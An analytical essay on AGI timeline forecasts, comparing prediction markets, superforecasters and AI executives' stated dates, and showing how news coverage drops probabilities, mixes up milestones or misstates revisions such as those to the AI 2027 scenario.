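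Thin trading makes these problems worse, because a few people can set a price and nobody has much to gain by correcting it. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2025 attracted about $358,000 of trading over its life, according to Struct, a site that tracks trades. Bets on a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, Drew reports. The price of the AGI contract was still accurate by the end, with Yes selling for a tenth of a cent in some of the last trades.

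Manifold's copy of the main Metaculus question has had just 23 traders and has shown an expected date of 2036. That date is an average over years up to 2100, so it isn't directly comparable with the Metaculus median of 2030.

Traders also have to guess how someone will apply the rules. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* borrowed Metaculus's question about weakly general AI but would be decided by whether "industry experts" agreed. One trader refused to bet, arguing that industry experts are biased. Another bet on No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system, which have more to do with the Metaculus rules than with AI.

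A trader who had bet heavily on AGI arriving after 2025 in Manifold's *AGI When?* market worried in the comments about losing everything if it came in 2051 or later, because it wasn't clear how the market would treat years beyond its range. The market also depends on a high-quality Turing test, and Manifold displayed the test's criteria as a draft while people were already trading.

Metaculus has a more formal procedure. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the written criteria as closely as they reasonably can. They resolve a question as "Ambiguous" if the facts remain unclear and annul it if the question is faulty, and in both cases nobody receives a score. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still complains that both prediction markets and Metaculus try to "screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". This seems harsh on Metaculus, whose rules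 are public, but forecasters on its AGI questions do have to predict how a future committee will read a checklist from the early 2020s, as well as how AI will progress.

### Forecasters with a track record

Other projects have put similar questions to people already known to forecast well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants worked in teams and explained their forecasts in writing. The median forecast of 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI, as Metaculus defines it, by about 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a small group of unusually successful forecasters, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, from which 80,000 Hours infers a 25% chance by roughly 2029.

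The 25% dates differ by almost twenty years, although both groups used the same definition and answered about a year apart. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's own dates had moved considerably earlier since 2022, so some of the gap reflects new evidence. But Samotsvety had also spent much more time studying AI. The tournament's superforecasters knew less about it, and some of their forecasts for growth in the computing power used to train AI had already proved too low.

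Interest in the subject also affects who forecasts on Metaculus. AI Impacts chooses whom to invite to its surveys, but anyone can join a Metaculus question. A person who enters an AGI forecast for less than one point probably finds AGI fascinating, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the site's forecasters are unusually interested in AI. Metaculus notes that combining forecasts cancels out individual biases only if the whole group isn't biased in the same way.

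Traders are also self-selected, and the interest-rate example shows why mildly sceptical people may stay out of a market even when they think the price is wrong.

Interest in AI can bias forecasters, but people who follow a field closely also know more about it. When Todd compared forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated that progress most, while AI experts had done better. A sample with no special interest in AI might therefore be more representative but less accurate.

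There is strong evidence that Metaculus forecasts short-term questions well. Events that it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and its community prediction beat more than 97% of entrants in a large yearly forecasting contest in both 2023 and 2024. It is unclear whether this skill carries over to AGI.

Metaculus has a weaker record on AI questions than on questions overall. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better and always answering 50% earns 0.25. When Metaculus analysed its AI questions, its forecasts scored 0.207, only modestly better than always answering 50%. On all questions that resolved in 2021, the community prediction scored 0.108. The AI questions may just have been harder, but the difference is a good reason not to assume that the AI forecasts are as accurate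 as the overall record suggests.

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work elsewhere keep producing dates that are too late. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander also reports that some experts don't think this shows a problem with the methods, since good forecasters will sometimes be surprised. However, repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance than a single surprise.

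Forecasters get almost no feedback from AGI questions themselves, and one who is wrong may not find out for decades. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Metaculus forecasters have already been too early on the weakly general AI question. When a Manifold user set up the market on weak AGI by the end of 2025, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. That date passed without a resolution, and by the end of that month the median in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) was 17 October 2027. Forecasters can underestimate AI and still predict too early a date for completing a checklist, especially if one item is a 1984 video game that AI companies have little reason to master under the stated rules.

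## What executives and public figures have said, and how to read it

Executives who give a date for AGI usually aren't held to a written definition or scored for accuracy, as Metaculus forecasters are. On 26 August 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors that for many tasks AI had already reached AGI. In an interview published the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

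Huang also said there was little point in arguing about AGI because the industry hasn't agreed on what intelligence is, let alone how to measure it. That objection is fair, but it also applies to his own announcement.

### What ten people have said

The table pairs an early statement by each of ten prominent people with a more recent one, with intervals such as "within five years" given as calendar years. The two sceptics are Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

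| Speaker | When and where | Milestone | Year given | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | May 2023, essay with colleagues | AI better than experts in most fields | By 2033 | Possibility |
| | August 2026, interview | AGI | End of 2026 | Date without a probability |
| | December 2026, podcast | The "singularity" | None ("on the eve") | Expectation |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | August 2023, podcast | AI that seems like an educated person for an hour | 2025 or 2026 | Possibility |
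| | January 2026, essay | "Powerful AI" | 2027 or 2028, perhaps much later | Possibility |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | May 2023, conference | AGI | A few years away, maybe by 2033 | Possibility |
| | 2026, news report | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 | Expectation |
| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind) | December 2009, blog | Human-level AGI | 2025 most likely, 2028 on average | Probabilities |
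| | December 2025, podcast | "Minimal AGI" | 2028 | 50% chance |
| Elon Musk (xAI, Tesla) | July 2020, interview | AI vastly smarter than people | By 2025 | Expectation |
| | January 2026, interview | AGI | 2026 | Expectation |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | November 2023, conference | AI fairly competitive with people on tests | By 2028 | Expectation |
| | August 2026, earnings call | AGI for many tasks | Already reached | Declaration |
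| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | January 2024, video | "Full general intelligence" | None | Company goal |
| | January 2026, earnings release | "Personal superintelligence" | Progress during 2026 | Company goal |
| Ray Kurzweil (inventor and author) | 1999, book | Human-level AI | 2029 | Firm prediction |
| | 2024, book | Human-level AI | 2029 | Firm prediction |
| Yann LeCun (then at Meta) | March 2024, podcast | Human-level AI | 2034 at the earliest | Expectation |
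| | October 2024, post on X | Human-level AI | Several years away, if not a decade | Expectation |
| Gary Marcus | Mid-2022, newsletter | AGI | Not by 2029 | Offer of a bet |
| | December 2025, newsletter | AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 | Firm prediction |

Two of these people were willing to bet on their dates. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and other people raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk didn't accept.

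Altman has changed the milestone so often that it is hard to say whether his dates have moved. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he gave no year (quoted in Futurism). That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" (reprinted in Newsio, 2025). A month later he said he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that can do things people can't (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

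By February 2026 Altman was talking about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Outlook Business reported his view that early versions might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. In August he was talking about AGI again, a term he had found unhelpful a year earlier. In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a point at which AI advances too quickly for people to understand or control. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date.

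Amodei's entries raise a similar problem. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might seem like a generally well-educated person within two or three years. In February 2025 he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. Critics noticed that 18 months later, his predicted date was still about two years away. However, seeming well educated in an hour's conversation is much easier than doing the work of a Nobel Prize winner, so both dates could be sincere and consistent. He still probably shouldn't get full credit for consistency, because listeners in 2023 could easily have taken the first milestone for AGI.

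### Turning a quotation into a forecast

In September 2024, Altman wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Many journalists covered his remarks on the subject over the following months, including Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*.

Two thousand days from Altman's post is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. If "a few" thousand can mean as many as nine thousand, the range runs to May 2049. LeCun, a supposed sceptic, calculated six to nine years on X and concluded that he didn't disagree with Altman, a supposed optimist, although he thought it could also take much longer.

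But "it is possible", like "could", gives no probability, so anyone who lists 2032 as Altman's median has made up the probability, which is the most important part of the forecast.

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". "Likely" should mean more than 50%, so his median for this milestone was no later than the end of 2026. We can't tell whether he meant 55% or 90%, or work out a 25% date. The milestone is also far short of AGI, so the sentence gives no AGI date. For robots that do tasks in the real world, Altman wrote only that 2027 "may" see them arrive, and "may", like "possible", can't be converted into a probability.

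Company goals differ from forecasts. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI expected its models to work like research interns within a year and aimed to have fully independent AI researchers by 2028 (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). A company can sensibly set a goal that it has a 30% chance of meeting, so a goal shows what the company is trying to build and roughly when it thinks success is conceivable. Its median estimate for success could be years later.

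Forecasts that AGI will arrive "by" a given year are also easy to misread. In 2022 Musk said that AGI would most likely be here by 2029, according to Fortune (2022). If he meant it, his median was earlier than 2029. Two years later, Fortune (2024) described his previous forecast as AGI not arriving until 2029. If that referred to the same remark, the article treated his latest likely date as the earliest.

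Even a stated probability may not make a forecast clear. In October 2025, Musk gave xAI's next model, Grok 5, a 10% chance of becoming the first AGI, according to Sherwood News (2026). This is unusually precise for him, but it covers only one model from one company, and he didn't define AGI. His unqualified prediction three months later that AGI would arrive in 2026 doesn't contradict it, since another company or a later model could reach AGI first.

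80,000 Hours converts company leaders' statements from January 2025 into a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, and marks the definition of AGI as unclear. This seems a reasonable summary of the general mood among the leaders. But most of them had never said 25%, so the figure is less solid than the 25% dates from surveys, where respondents gave probabilities.

### Fixed dates and receding dates

When someone has given several dates for roughly the same milestone, there is a simple test of consistency. Plot the predicted year against the year of the statement and look at the slope. For two statements it is

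slope = (later prediction − earlier prediction) / (years between the statements)

A slope near 0 means that the speaker keeps predicting the same date. A slope near 1 means that the speaker keeps predicting AGI the same number of years away. A negative slope means that the speaker has moved the date earlier.

Kurzweil gave 2029 as his date for AGI in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. Because the date stayed the same, the predicted wait shrank from 30 years to five.

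Legg has been almost as steady, and he gave probabilities. He described his early forecast as a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates. The curve peaked at 2025 and had an average of 2028, so its median was about 2027. His median in December 2025 was 2028, so it had moved by about one year over 16 years, a slope of roughly 0.06.

Musk's dates are much less steady:

| Year of statement | Predicted year | Years ahead |
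|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2025 | 5 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 7 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 1 |
| 2026 | 2026 | Less than 1 |

The 2024 entry is based on a post from May of that year, in which Musk answered "Next year" when a Google product manager asked how long it would be until AGI. In December 2025, a few weeks before that deadline, he said that xAI might get there as soon as 2026. By calendar year, his forecast had moved back one year in one year. Gizmodo (2025) compared the two statements and described the change as a postponement of the robot uprising.

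This result depends on small choices, such as which news report to use. Musk made a similar prediction in April 2024, which Fortune reported as "next year" and Sherwood News as within two years. Under the Sherwood News version, his predicted year would be 2026 in both 2024 and 2025, and the slope would be 0.

Fitting a straight line to all five of Musk's predictions causes a bigger problem, because the best fit has a slope of −0.06, almost as flat as Kurzweil's. Musk's date moved from 2025 to 2029, back to 2025 and then to 2026, and these moves nearly cancel. Readers therefore also need to check how far the predictions lie from the line. Kurzweil's predictions lie exactly on his line, while Musk's 2022 prediction is almost three years off his.

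A slope of 1 can come from a consistent belief, even though it looks bad. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 6.6 years. Their median forecast will therefore stay about 6.6 years away until AGI arrives.

Saying "next year" repeatedly is harder to defend. If someone gives AGI at least a 50% chance in each coming year and her probabilities are sound, the chance of five misses in a row is at most about 3%. Musk has fewer than five misses on AGI. His two predictions for 2025 failed, his 2026 deadline was still a few weeks away in early December, and his 2029 deadline is still open. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists his claim about AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed.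 Tesla provides more evidence. Fortune noted in 2024 that he had been promising self-driving Teslas for years and that the Cybertruck came out more than two years late.

Keeping a fixed date isn't evidence of accuracy. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 looked far too early to most AI researchers in 1999, and by late 2026 it was close to the Metaculus median. But a forecaster who follows the evidence would normally change her mind at least a little over 25 years, and Kurzweil's published date doesn't show whether he did. Researchers' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier around the release of ChatGPT, while his stayed at 2029.

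### Money, recruitment and belief

People usually discount executives' dates because the executives need money. Futurism argued that Altman's January 2025 claim to know how to build AGI suited OpenAI's need for ever more funding and computing power. In August 2026 新智元 made the same argument about his end-of-2026 date. It argued that Altman needed something impressive to announce before OpenAI went public, which was planned for 2027. By then OpenAI would face a profitable competitor that had already listed and was worth twice as much.

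Musk's record allows a rough check on this argument. In 2022, before he owned an AI company, he gave 2029 as his date. He founded xAI in March 2023, and a year later, with its chatbot Grok on the market, he gave 2025. Salesmanship could explain the change, but so could the release of GPT-4, also in March 2023. Many people with nothing to sell moved their dates earlier at around that time. Musk had also given 2025 once before, in 2020, when he had no chatbot to promote.

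In March 2026 Musk went further and said that Tesla would be one of the first companies to reach AGI. Electrek (2026), which was openly hostile to the claim, pointed out that Tesla's deliveries had fallen by 9% in 2025 and its annual revenue had dropped for the first time. The timing is suspicious, but it can't show what he believes.

OpenAI once had a more direct financial interest in declaring AGI. Its board decided when the company had attained AGI, and its licences to Microsoft did not cover any such system (Fortune, 2024). By September 2026 the contract no longer depended on a declaration, and when reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI saw no downside in using it. Siegler may be too cynical about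 Brockman's beliefs, but a declaration with no formal consequences is weaker evidence than one that would have triggered a legal dispute.

Recruitment is another incentive. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025) asked Altman how OpenAI had attracted so many leading researchers early on, often for less money than competitors offered. He said that the pitch was "just come build AGI", and that this was so heretical at the time that it put off 99% of people. He meant this as praise for those who joined, but it also means that OpenAI's first staff already thought AGI was achievable, whatever the evidence. The culture seems to have reinforced this belief. Fortune (2025) describes the company's former chief scientist leading colleagues in campfire chants of "Feel the AGI!", and a head of sales who called her team "AGI Sherpas".

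People who expected AGI in 2100 had little reason to found an AGI company in 2015, so the founders' average date was bound to be early. Readers should discount Altman's and Amodei's dates for this selection effect, even if they think both men are sincere.

Researchers also predicted very early dates before AI was a business. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Both were academics with no shares to sell, though they did need research grants. The archive collects failed and still-open predictions, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail, but it does suggest that enthusiasm for one's own field is enough to produce an early date.

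The incentives also don't always favour an early date. In January 2025, the month he claimed to know how to build AGI, Altman told his followers to lower their expectations after rumours spread that OpenAI already had it. In December 2026 he said that governments would need to limit how intelligent models become relative to people, a conclusion he found hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". Such warnings may also advertise the product's power, but they invite regulation that could cost OpenAI a lot of money, so hype doesn't seem to explain them fully.

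### What company leaders can see

The best reason to take executives seriously is that they have used models that nobody outside the company has seen. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* reports that in July 2026 Altman said AGI was very close and GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold. He added that he might be too confident about the models OpenAI was about to release. On the day Astra came out, he said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* contrasts this with a cheerful pitch to entrepreneurs four days later. Outsiders could test the claims about Astra within days, but they had only the company's word about the generation after it.

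80,000 Hours adds that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, although too optimistic. It expects progress to be slower than they say, but maybe only by a few years. Adding a few years to executives' dates is probably better than ignoring them, at least for executives whose dates don't shift as much as Musk's.

This access helps more with near-term forecasts than with distant ones. Executives may see a model months before the public does, and they know what their laboratory plans to train next. That helps them judge whether AI will do the work of a research intern within a year, but it is much less useful for forecasts about 2035, which depend on research that nobody has done yet. An executive's long-range date therefore deserves little more weight than that of any other well-informed researcher.

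People with similar access also disagree. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave both dates in the table, and could presumably see whatever the company was training. He still expected human-level AI to take at least several years, and possibly more than a decade, because he thinks large language models lack an understanding of the physical world and that making them bigger won't supply it. Meta wasn't the leading laboratory at the time, so he may have seen less impressive models than Altman or Amodei had. But he objected mainly to the whole approach, so seeing the next model early wouldn't necessarily have changed his mind.

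## How journalism turns forecasts into headlines

Most people learn about AGI surveys and forecasters' models from news stories, or only from headlines. This coverage can leave out a forecast's probability, its definition of AGI, the range of opinion behind it and its date.

### How 45 years became 2051

In 2016 the ESPAI team contacted 1,634 AI researchers, and 352 of them replied. In the abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and her four co-authors summarized the answers as a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years and a 50% chance of it automating all jobs within 120. This summary kept the probability, but giving a single estimate for each question left out how widely the researchers disagreed.

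For narrower tasks, the abstract also left out the probability. It says researchers "predict" that AI will outperform people at driving a truck by 2027 and at surgery by 2053. These too were dates by which researchers gave a 50% chance, so some information was lost before any journalist saw the paper.

Business Insider then turned the waiting times into calendar years. Weller and Gould (2017) wrote in *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* that AI could automate all human tasks by 2051 and all human jobs by 2136, without giving a probability for either year. The second year is right, but the first is probably an addition error, since 45 years after 2016 is 2061.

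Weller and Gould also opened by telling readers not to expect a human driving an 18-wheeler by 2027. The researchers had given roughly even odds that machines would be able to do a truck driver's job by then, not that haulage companies would have replaced their drivers.

The World Economic Forum republished that story in June 2017 and ran another the following month. The headline of its *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) ended with "according to Oxford University". Grace's team had a base at an Oxford institute, but the forecasts came from researchers around the world, as the article explained. A reader who saw only the headline would have thought that the university had worked out when robots would take people's jobs.

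Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* shows the gap between headline and text most clearly. Its first sentence reports the forecast almost exactly, as a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans in all tasks by 2060. The headline keeps the year and milestone but omits the 50%, so it presents an even chance as something experts predict will happen.

Many outlets covered the survey, including the BBC, *Newsweek*, *New Scientist*, *MIT Technology Review* and *The Economist*. Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, placed the paper 16th in its 2017 ranking of the most discussed academic articles.

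### Choosing between 2027 and 2116

The 2023 wave covered the same two milestones, and journalists could choose an early date or a late one for each. *Katja Grace*, Pillay's (2024) profile of the survey's leader in *TIME*, gave a 10% chance that machines could outperform humans "in almost every task" by 2027. For the workplace news site Allwork.Space, Catacora (2024) chose the 50% date for the automation of all human jobs, and put that date, 2116, in the headline of *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs*. The two dates come from the same survey and are 89 years apart.

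Both stories gave a probability, which makes them better than most of the 2017 coverage, and Catacora put it in the headline. But either date alone gives a one-sided picture. Pillay reported a small chance of very early arrival but left out 2047, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance. Catacora's headline could reassure workers even if the same researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task in their jobs by mid-century.

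Pillay also wrote that the 2027 date was a decade earlier than in the previous survey. The 10% date had moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027. The 50% date had moved by 13 years, so Pillay seems to have mistakenly applied the change in the 50% date to the 10% date. The profile also conflated the two milestones, introducing the 2027 date in a passage about when AI might "replace every working individual".

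Catacora's article opened by saying that widespread job automation was "on the horizon", although the date in its headline was 92 years away. It drew on an earlier report by the technology site ZDNET and placed Grace at the University of California, Berkeley, whereas Oxford had received the credit in 2017.

Other journalists focused on the danger rather than the dates. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, a story for the science site IFLScience, led with the 5% chance that researchers gave to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Felton also quoted the survey team's statement that researchers now expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner than they had in 2022, depending on the question. The story never gave the new dates, so readers couldn't tell when researchers now expected it.

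Felton called the 5% a mean, but it was a median. AI Impacts reports medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A mean of 5% is hard to believe because Felton's story also quotes the team as saying that between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance above 10%. If half of a group answers more than 10%, the average must be above 5% even if everyone else answers zero.

Even so, a garbled story about a survey of 2,778 researchers may leave readers better informed than an accurate quotation from one executive. Grace made a similar point, telling Pillay that without the surveys, people might judge opinion in the field by "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter", which would give them quite a different picture.

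### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, described in detail how AI companies might automate their own programming and research and develop superintelligence before the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. They set a high threshold for AGI, defining it as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

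The title *AI 2027* made the forecast easy to misread, because it gives a single year and few readers ask whether that year is a mode or a median. Co-author Scott Alexander announced the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The scenario's page had no prominent note about modes and medians until November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

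Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 from December 2022 until early 2025, including when the group wrote its first draft. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, so a journalist who gave 2027 as his median at publication in April was using a figure two months out of date.

The AI Futures Project has since published a record of how both men's medians changed. The authors said their AGI medians had moved by a year and a half, so the April 2026 entries below are approximate figures calculated by subtracting that amount.

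| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

### The postponement of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, which gave later dates than its previous one. In January *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *The Independent*, the *Daily Mirror*, *Inc* and *The Washington Post* also covered the change.

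The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to all of these stories. It said that *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Mirror* had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. It also said that the four outlets other than *Inc* had compared the old mode with a new figure closer to a median, and had treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's when the site showed results based on Lifland's assumptions.

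Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't changed. Suppose a forecaster's most likely year for AGI (the mode) is 2027 and her median is 2030, and both stay the same. A reporter who prints the first number one year and the second the next will announce a three-year postponement.

In this case the authors had changed their minds, so the stories got the direction of the change right. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The group has an obvious interest in defending its reputation, but it backs most entries in its record with dated public statements that outsiders can check. It also accepts part of the blame, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

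The details in *The Independent*'s story *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* were accurate but confusing together. The story correctly described 2027 as the most likely year in the original scenario, and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published" and his new estimate of "around 2030". Further down, it reported a delay of about three years and gave 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence. A careful reader could have worked out that 2030 and 2034 referred to different milestones, and that the original forecast had never been a firm 2027. Someone skimming the story would probably remember that the expert had said 2027 and now said 2034.

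*The Independent* also presented the quotation as Kokotajlo's explanation of the December revision, but the group's record dates it to November. He had been giving a later date in public since August, when his median was already the end of 2029. The change took most of a year, though it looked like a sudden reversal in January.

### Old news in October

On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define this milestone as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5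 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened slightly again.

On 12 October, the website Auton AI News published *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). Voss wrote that Kokotajlo had given AGI a deadline and "Now he's moved it", with his median going from 2027 to 2034. Voss said that the revision dated from January but mentioned neither of the two later updates, and quoted "somewhat slower" from a post Kokotajlo wrote eleven months before the article.

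Voss misreported both Kokotajlo's original AGI forecast and his revised one. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out and December 2030 after the January revision. The 2034 date was for superintelligence, as Voss wrote in the paragraph after the claim about AGI. Voss also wrote that Kokotajlo expected autonomous coding systems in the early 2030s, which is much closer to Lifland's January estimate than to Kokotajlo's.

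By the time the article appeared, Kokotajlo's median was only about a year later than it had been at publication. A reader of the headline would have thought it was seven years later and that he was still moving his dates back.

The website's small size and low standards probably explain part of this, but each error also resembles something in earlier coverage. Four larger outlets had already confused Lifland's results with Kokotajlo's views, and *The Independent* had put 2027 and 2034 in the same story. Whether or not Voss read those stories, the article contains the kind of mistake that happens when a writer copies a date without its milestone.

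The August update added a condition that later stories could easily omit. From then on, the authors would forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They had previously been unclear about whether their dates allowed for government intervention or other deliberate slowdowns. Someone who thinks governments will probably slow AI down could accept every number in the update and still expect AGI years later. A headline giving Kokotajlo's latest median as the year he expects AGI would be slightly wrong even if it copied the number correctly.

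### Sceptical stories

Journalists who play AGI down can lose the same information as those who play it up. Voss supported the postponement with a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This finding is relevant because the leading companies have invested heavily in scaling, but it concerns the method and gives no date. A researcher could doubt that bigger versions of today's models will be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years.

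The other evidence varied in age. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, said in 2024 that language models had set AGI back by five to ten years, and his remark recirculated in October 2026. Gary Marcus's complaint about fact-checking was from January 2025, and the hardware researcher Tim Dettmers predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027. Voss dated each statement, which many writers don't do, and also included test results from September 2026. Still, the older statements described or predicted systems that had since been replaced several times. A sceptic's argument may still hold for newer models, but readers need to know whether the sceptic has examined them.

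The 2116 headline is a milder case of the same thing. It reports a real result with its probability, but it sounds reassuring mainly because it omits the other milestone.

### Several forecasts side by side

Some journalists put several forecasts in one article, so readers can at least see the disagreement. The day after *AI 2027* came out, *Fortune* (2025) compared it with the views of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Google DeepMind had called AGI "plausible" by 2030. Amodei expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within two to three years. *Fortune* described Google DeepMind's forecast as a "slightly lengthier timeline".

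That ranking is valid only if the two statements are the same kind of claim. "Plausible", like "could", gives no probability, so Google's median might be decades away, whereas Amodei said what he expected, which suggests at least even odds. Their forecasts could differ by much more than the two or three years between the dates, and readers can't tell from the article whether they do.

Lee did better in November 2026 with a table of three forecasts: the State of AI Report's "AGI 2027", the AI Futures Project's date of 2028 for an automated coder, and the LEAP panel's median of 2050 for AGI. The table lists who made each forecast, when they published it, what they were predicting and how they defined it, with "none" entered for the State of AI Report's definition. Readers can quickly see that the three dates answer different questions.

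Lee's table also had an outdated entry. It used the AI Futures Project's April figures, although the group had published new ones in August. But it printed the April date and noted that the group updates its forecasts quarterly, so readers who wanted the latest number knew to look for it. Voss gave the month of the revision but didn't indicate that a newer forecast existed. The extra rows in Lee's table took up very little space, so lack of room can't fully explain why they are missing elsewhere.

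### What studies of AI news have measured

Systematic studies of AI news have mostly looked at its tone and sources. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), analysed *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to June 2016. They paid online workers to rate the optimism or pessimism of paragraphs that mentioned AI and to mark particular hopes and fears. Coverage rose sharply after 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout the period, by roughly two or three to one, though worries about losing control of AI became more common towards the end.

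Optimism in this sense is different from expecting AGI soon. A journalist can be enthusiastic about AI in hospitals without mentioning AGI, or predict superintelligence in three years and fear it. The study does suggest that newspapers weren't simply spreading fear, at least before 2016.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a Reuters Institute study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, examined 760 articles that six British news outlets published over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. If the same pattern holds for stories about AGI, readers will see executives' predicted dates for AGI more often than researchers', but this is only a reasonable guess because the sample is from one country and predates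 ChatGPT by four years.

Neither study recorded the dates that articles gave for AGI, and there doesn't seem to be a systematic count of them. The stories about ESPAI and *AI 2027* show that established outlets can leave out a probability or confuse two milestones, but a handful of examples can't show how often this happens. The examples may also be worse than average, because the AI Futures Project wrote about the January stories for their mistakes and had no reason to list accurate coverage.

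## How far apart the dates have been since 2006

For a fair comparison, two AGI forecasts should be about the same milestone, use the same probability and come from about the same time. Headlines tend to omit these details. Few published pairs meet all three conditions, but some can be adjusted to make them more comparable, and for others the share of the gap that comes from the mismatch can be estimated.

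### Putting two dates on a common basis

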